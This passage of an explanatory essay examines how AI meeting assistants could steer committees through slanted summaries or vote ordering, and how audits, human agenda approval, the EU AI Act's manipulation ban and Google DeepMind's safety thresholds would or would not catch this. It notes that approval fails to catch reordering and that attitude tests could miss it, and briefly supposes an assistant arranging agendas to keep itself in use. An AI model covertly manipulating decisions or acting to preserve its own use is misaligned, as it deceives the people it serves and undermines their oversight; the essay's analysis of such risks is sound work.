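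Members can also ask to see the operator's instructions. These would reveal an aim like the ones that slanted the summaries in JANUS, and an auditor could use them to decide which outcomes to watch. If operators object that their prompts are trade secrets, an independent auditor could read them instead. Disclosure won't reveal a leaning that comes from the model's training. Judging by the city-budget experiment, it may also do little to protect members.

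A supplier that audits outcomes across its customers' committees has little reason to publish a bad result. A large customer could use its contract to require access for an outside auditor, but a small charity would have to rely on a regulator or on other customers.

Human approval of the agenda is probably the most common safeguard, but it is weak against a change in the order of items. The trustees' chair would see either "roof, caseworker" or "caseworker, roof". Both look reasonable, and nothing on the agenda shows that they lead to different decisions. A busy chair who has already approved many sensible agendas is also unlikely to study the next one closely. Approval could even make matters worse if members stop asking questions because a person has signed off the agenda.

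Approval works better for checking the list of options than for checking their order. A chair who knows that the roof leaks will notice if roof repairs are missing from the agenda. For the order, the committee could approve a rule once, such as taking motions in order of receipt, and anyone could then check each agenda against it. Delegates can exploit a known rule by timing their submissions, but drawing lots for the order avoids that.

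### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, in force since 2 February 2025, prohibits some manipulative AI systems. The European Commission divides the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone places the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort the behaviour of a person or group materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have.
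4. The result causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The fine for breaking the ban can reach 35 million euros or, for a company, 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. The Commission's guidelines, published in February 2025, explain how it interprets the ban. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices* that these guidelines are not binding.

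A slanted summary made of true facts could meet the second condition. The European Commission cites a consumer-law ruling by the EU's highest court that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts people's decisions. The Commission also lists misdirection, or drawing attention to some content so that people miss other content, as an example of a subliminal technique. Nobody has to intend the manipulation, because the ban also covers systems that pick up manipulative techniques in training. But the ban doesn't cover incidental manipulation if the provider has taken appropriate precautions, so an alphabetical agenda would probably be lawful.

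The ban seems to apply more clearly to hiding an option than to changing the order of votes. Ana, Ben and Chloe vote for what they prefer in both meetings, and the secretary's numbering changes only which questions they face. One could argue that the group still makes a decision it would not otherwise have made, and the Act does mention groups. The Commission adds that an informed decision requires knowledge of the available options and of the system's possible effects on one's behaviour, knowledge the trustees lack. But the Commission also wants the ban read narrowly, and its examples are mostly about chatbots, advertising and scams.

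The strategic voters who end up with *w* are a different case, because nothing is hidden from them. The Commission says the ban can cover techniques that people notice but can't resist. However, a court might well blame the committee's rules for the outcome instead.

Most steering would not meet the fourth condition, significant harm. Steering a charity into repairing its roof instead of hiring a caseworker, for example, probably wouldn't cause enough harm. Steering a pension board into a ruinous investment is more likely to qualify, because harm to other people counts and the savers could lose a great deal. The Commission also considers how many people a system affects and whether the harm is reversible, but it requires the effect on individuals to be material and significant in each case. If an assistant led twenty committees in a thousand to choose a slightly more expensive supplier, the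 total cost might be large without any one person suffering enough harm.

EU consumer law does not require the harm to be significant, but it protects only people buying for themselves. A board choosing a supplier for its company would have to rely on other protections, such as its contract with the assistant's operator.

### Thresholds for the most capable models

The EU also published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 for companies that develop general-purpose AI models. For the most capable models, it names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers must assess. This covers strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. That could include a truthful but slanted briefing for a cabinet or a central bank's board. The description doesn't fit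 a change in the order of votes well, since such a change needn't persuade or deceive anyone. The code is about risks on the scale of the whole EU market, so a model that steered one committee would not qualify, but one that steered thousands might if the decisions mattered enough.

Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety rules in September 2025. The current edition, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), applies the threshold to models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts by interacting with people. The resulting harm must be severe in scale and beyond what would happen without generative AI. Google calls the threshold exploratory. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, reports that this edition dates from April 2026 and was still the newest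 in late September that year.

That definition doesn't require the model to lie, so a facilitator that changed minds with true statements could count. An assistant that only reordered votes would not meet the definition, because the members' beliefs stay the same. Google's tests might not detect such an assistant either. In a study Google DeepMind (2026) described in March, researchers measured people's attitudes, randomly assigned them to explicit steering, less explicit steering or no AI, and then measured their attitudes and behaviour. If the assistant only reordered the votes, the trustees' attitudes would be the same before and after the meeting.

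The threshold also concerns misuse, where somebody uses the model to cause harm, so a leaning that nobody chose would fall outside it. Google has a separate threshold for models that pursue aims of their own. A model reaches it when it is aware enough of its situation, and good enough at avoiding basic oversight, that Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. An assistant that arranged agendas to keep itself in use might be a small example of that.

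The severity requirement excludes nearly every case here. In April, Google introduced a lower tier for harm that is significant but not severe. It covers weapons such as biological and chemical agents, and models that might escape control, but not manipulation. Google argues that harm from manipulation develops relatively slowly and that society can defend itself, but it gives this as a reason against costlier protection of the model's files from theft, not for leaving out smaller harms.

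If a model reaches the manipulation threshold, Google has to prepare safeguards and a written case that they are adequate, and an internal body decides whether to release the model. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises this process for relying on the company's own judgment with little outside accountability. However, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) covers independent external testing for harmful manipulation as well as the company's own assessment.
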